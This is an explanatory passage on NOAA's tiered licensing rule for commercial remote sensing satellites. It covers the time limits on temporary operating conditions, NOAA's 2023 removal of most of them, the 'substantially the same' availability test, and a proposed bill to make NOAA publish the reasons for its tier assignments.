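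The rule also limits how long the government can rely on an American lead. Temporary conditions on a tier 3 satellite last a year and can be extended twice. After that, only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state can ask for more time. The government is supposed to use the delay to find other ways to protect its operations. In the simple model's terms, the government assumes that the lead time *T* is short and works to reduce the harm *V*.

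In July 2023 NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). A few remained at the defense secretary's request, and the secretary must justify them again each year. The temporary conditions had a deadline and expired whether or not a foreign company had caught up, so the deadline did more than any new estimate to end the restrictions.

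A fixed test still requires judgment. Under the rule, as published on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, images are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other, considering factors such as detail and how often the satellite passes. NOAA has seven days to choose a tier after it accepts an application as complete, and the Defense and State departments can appeal. Images count as available only if someone other than a government can readily get them, so what a foreign military can see with its own satellites doesn't count. NOAA could therefore restrict an American company to hide something from China that China already photographs, although the restriction might still hide it from countries without such satellites.

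The rule also clearly benefited satellite companies. The Space Review called it a surprising turn in their favour, and one of NOAA's stated aims was to keep American industry in the lead. NOAA published the test and the reasoning behind it, so critics can argue about both, but they have less information about how NOAA applies the test to a particular satellite. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1325, would make NOAA publish its reasons for assigning tiers, according to SatNews (2026). Competitors and outside experts could then point out foreign products that NOAA had overlooked or overrated.
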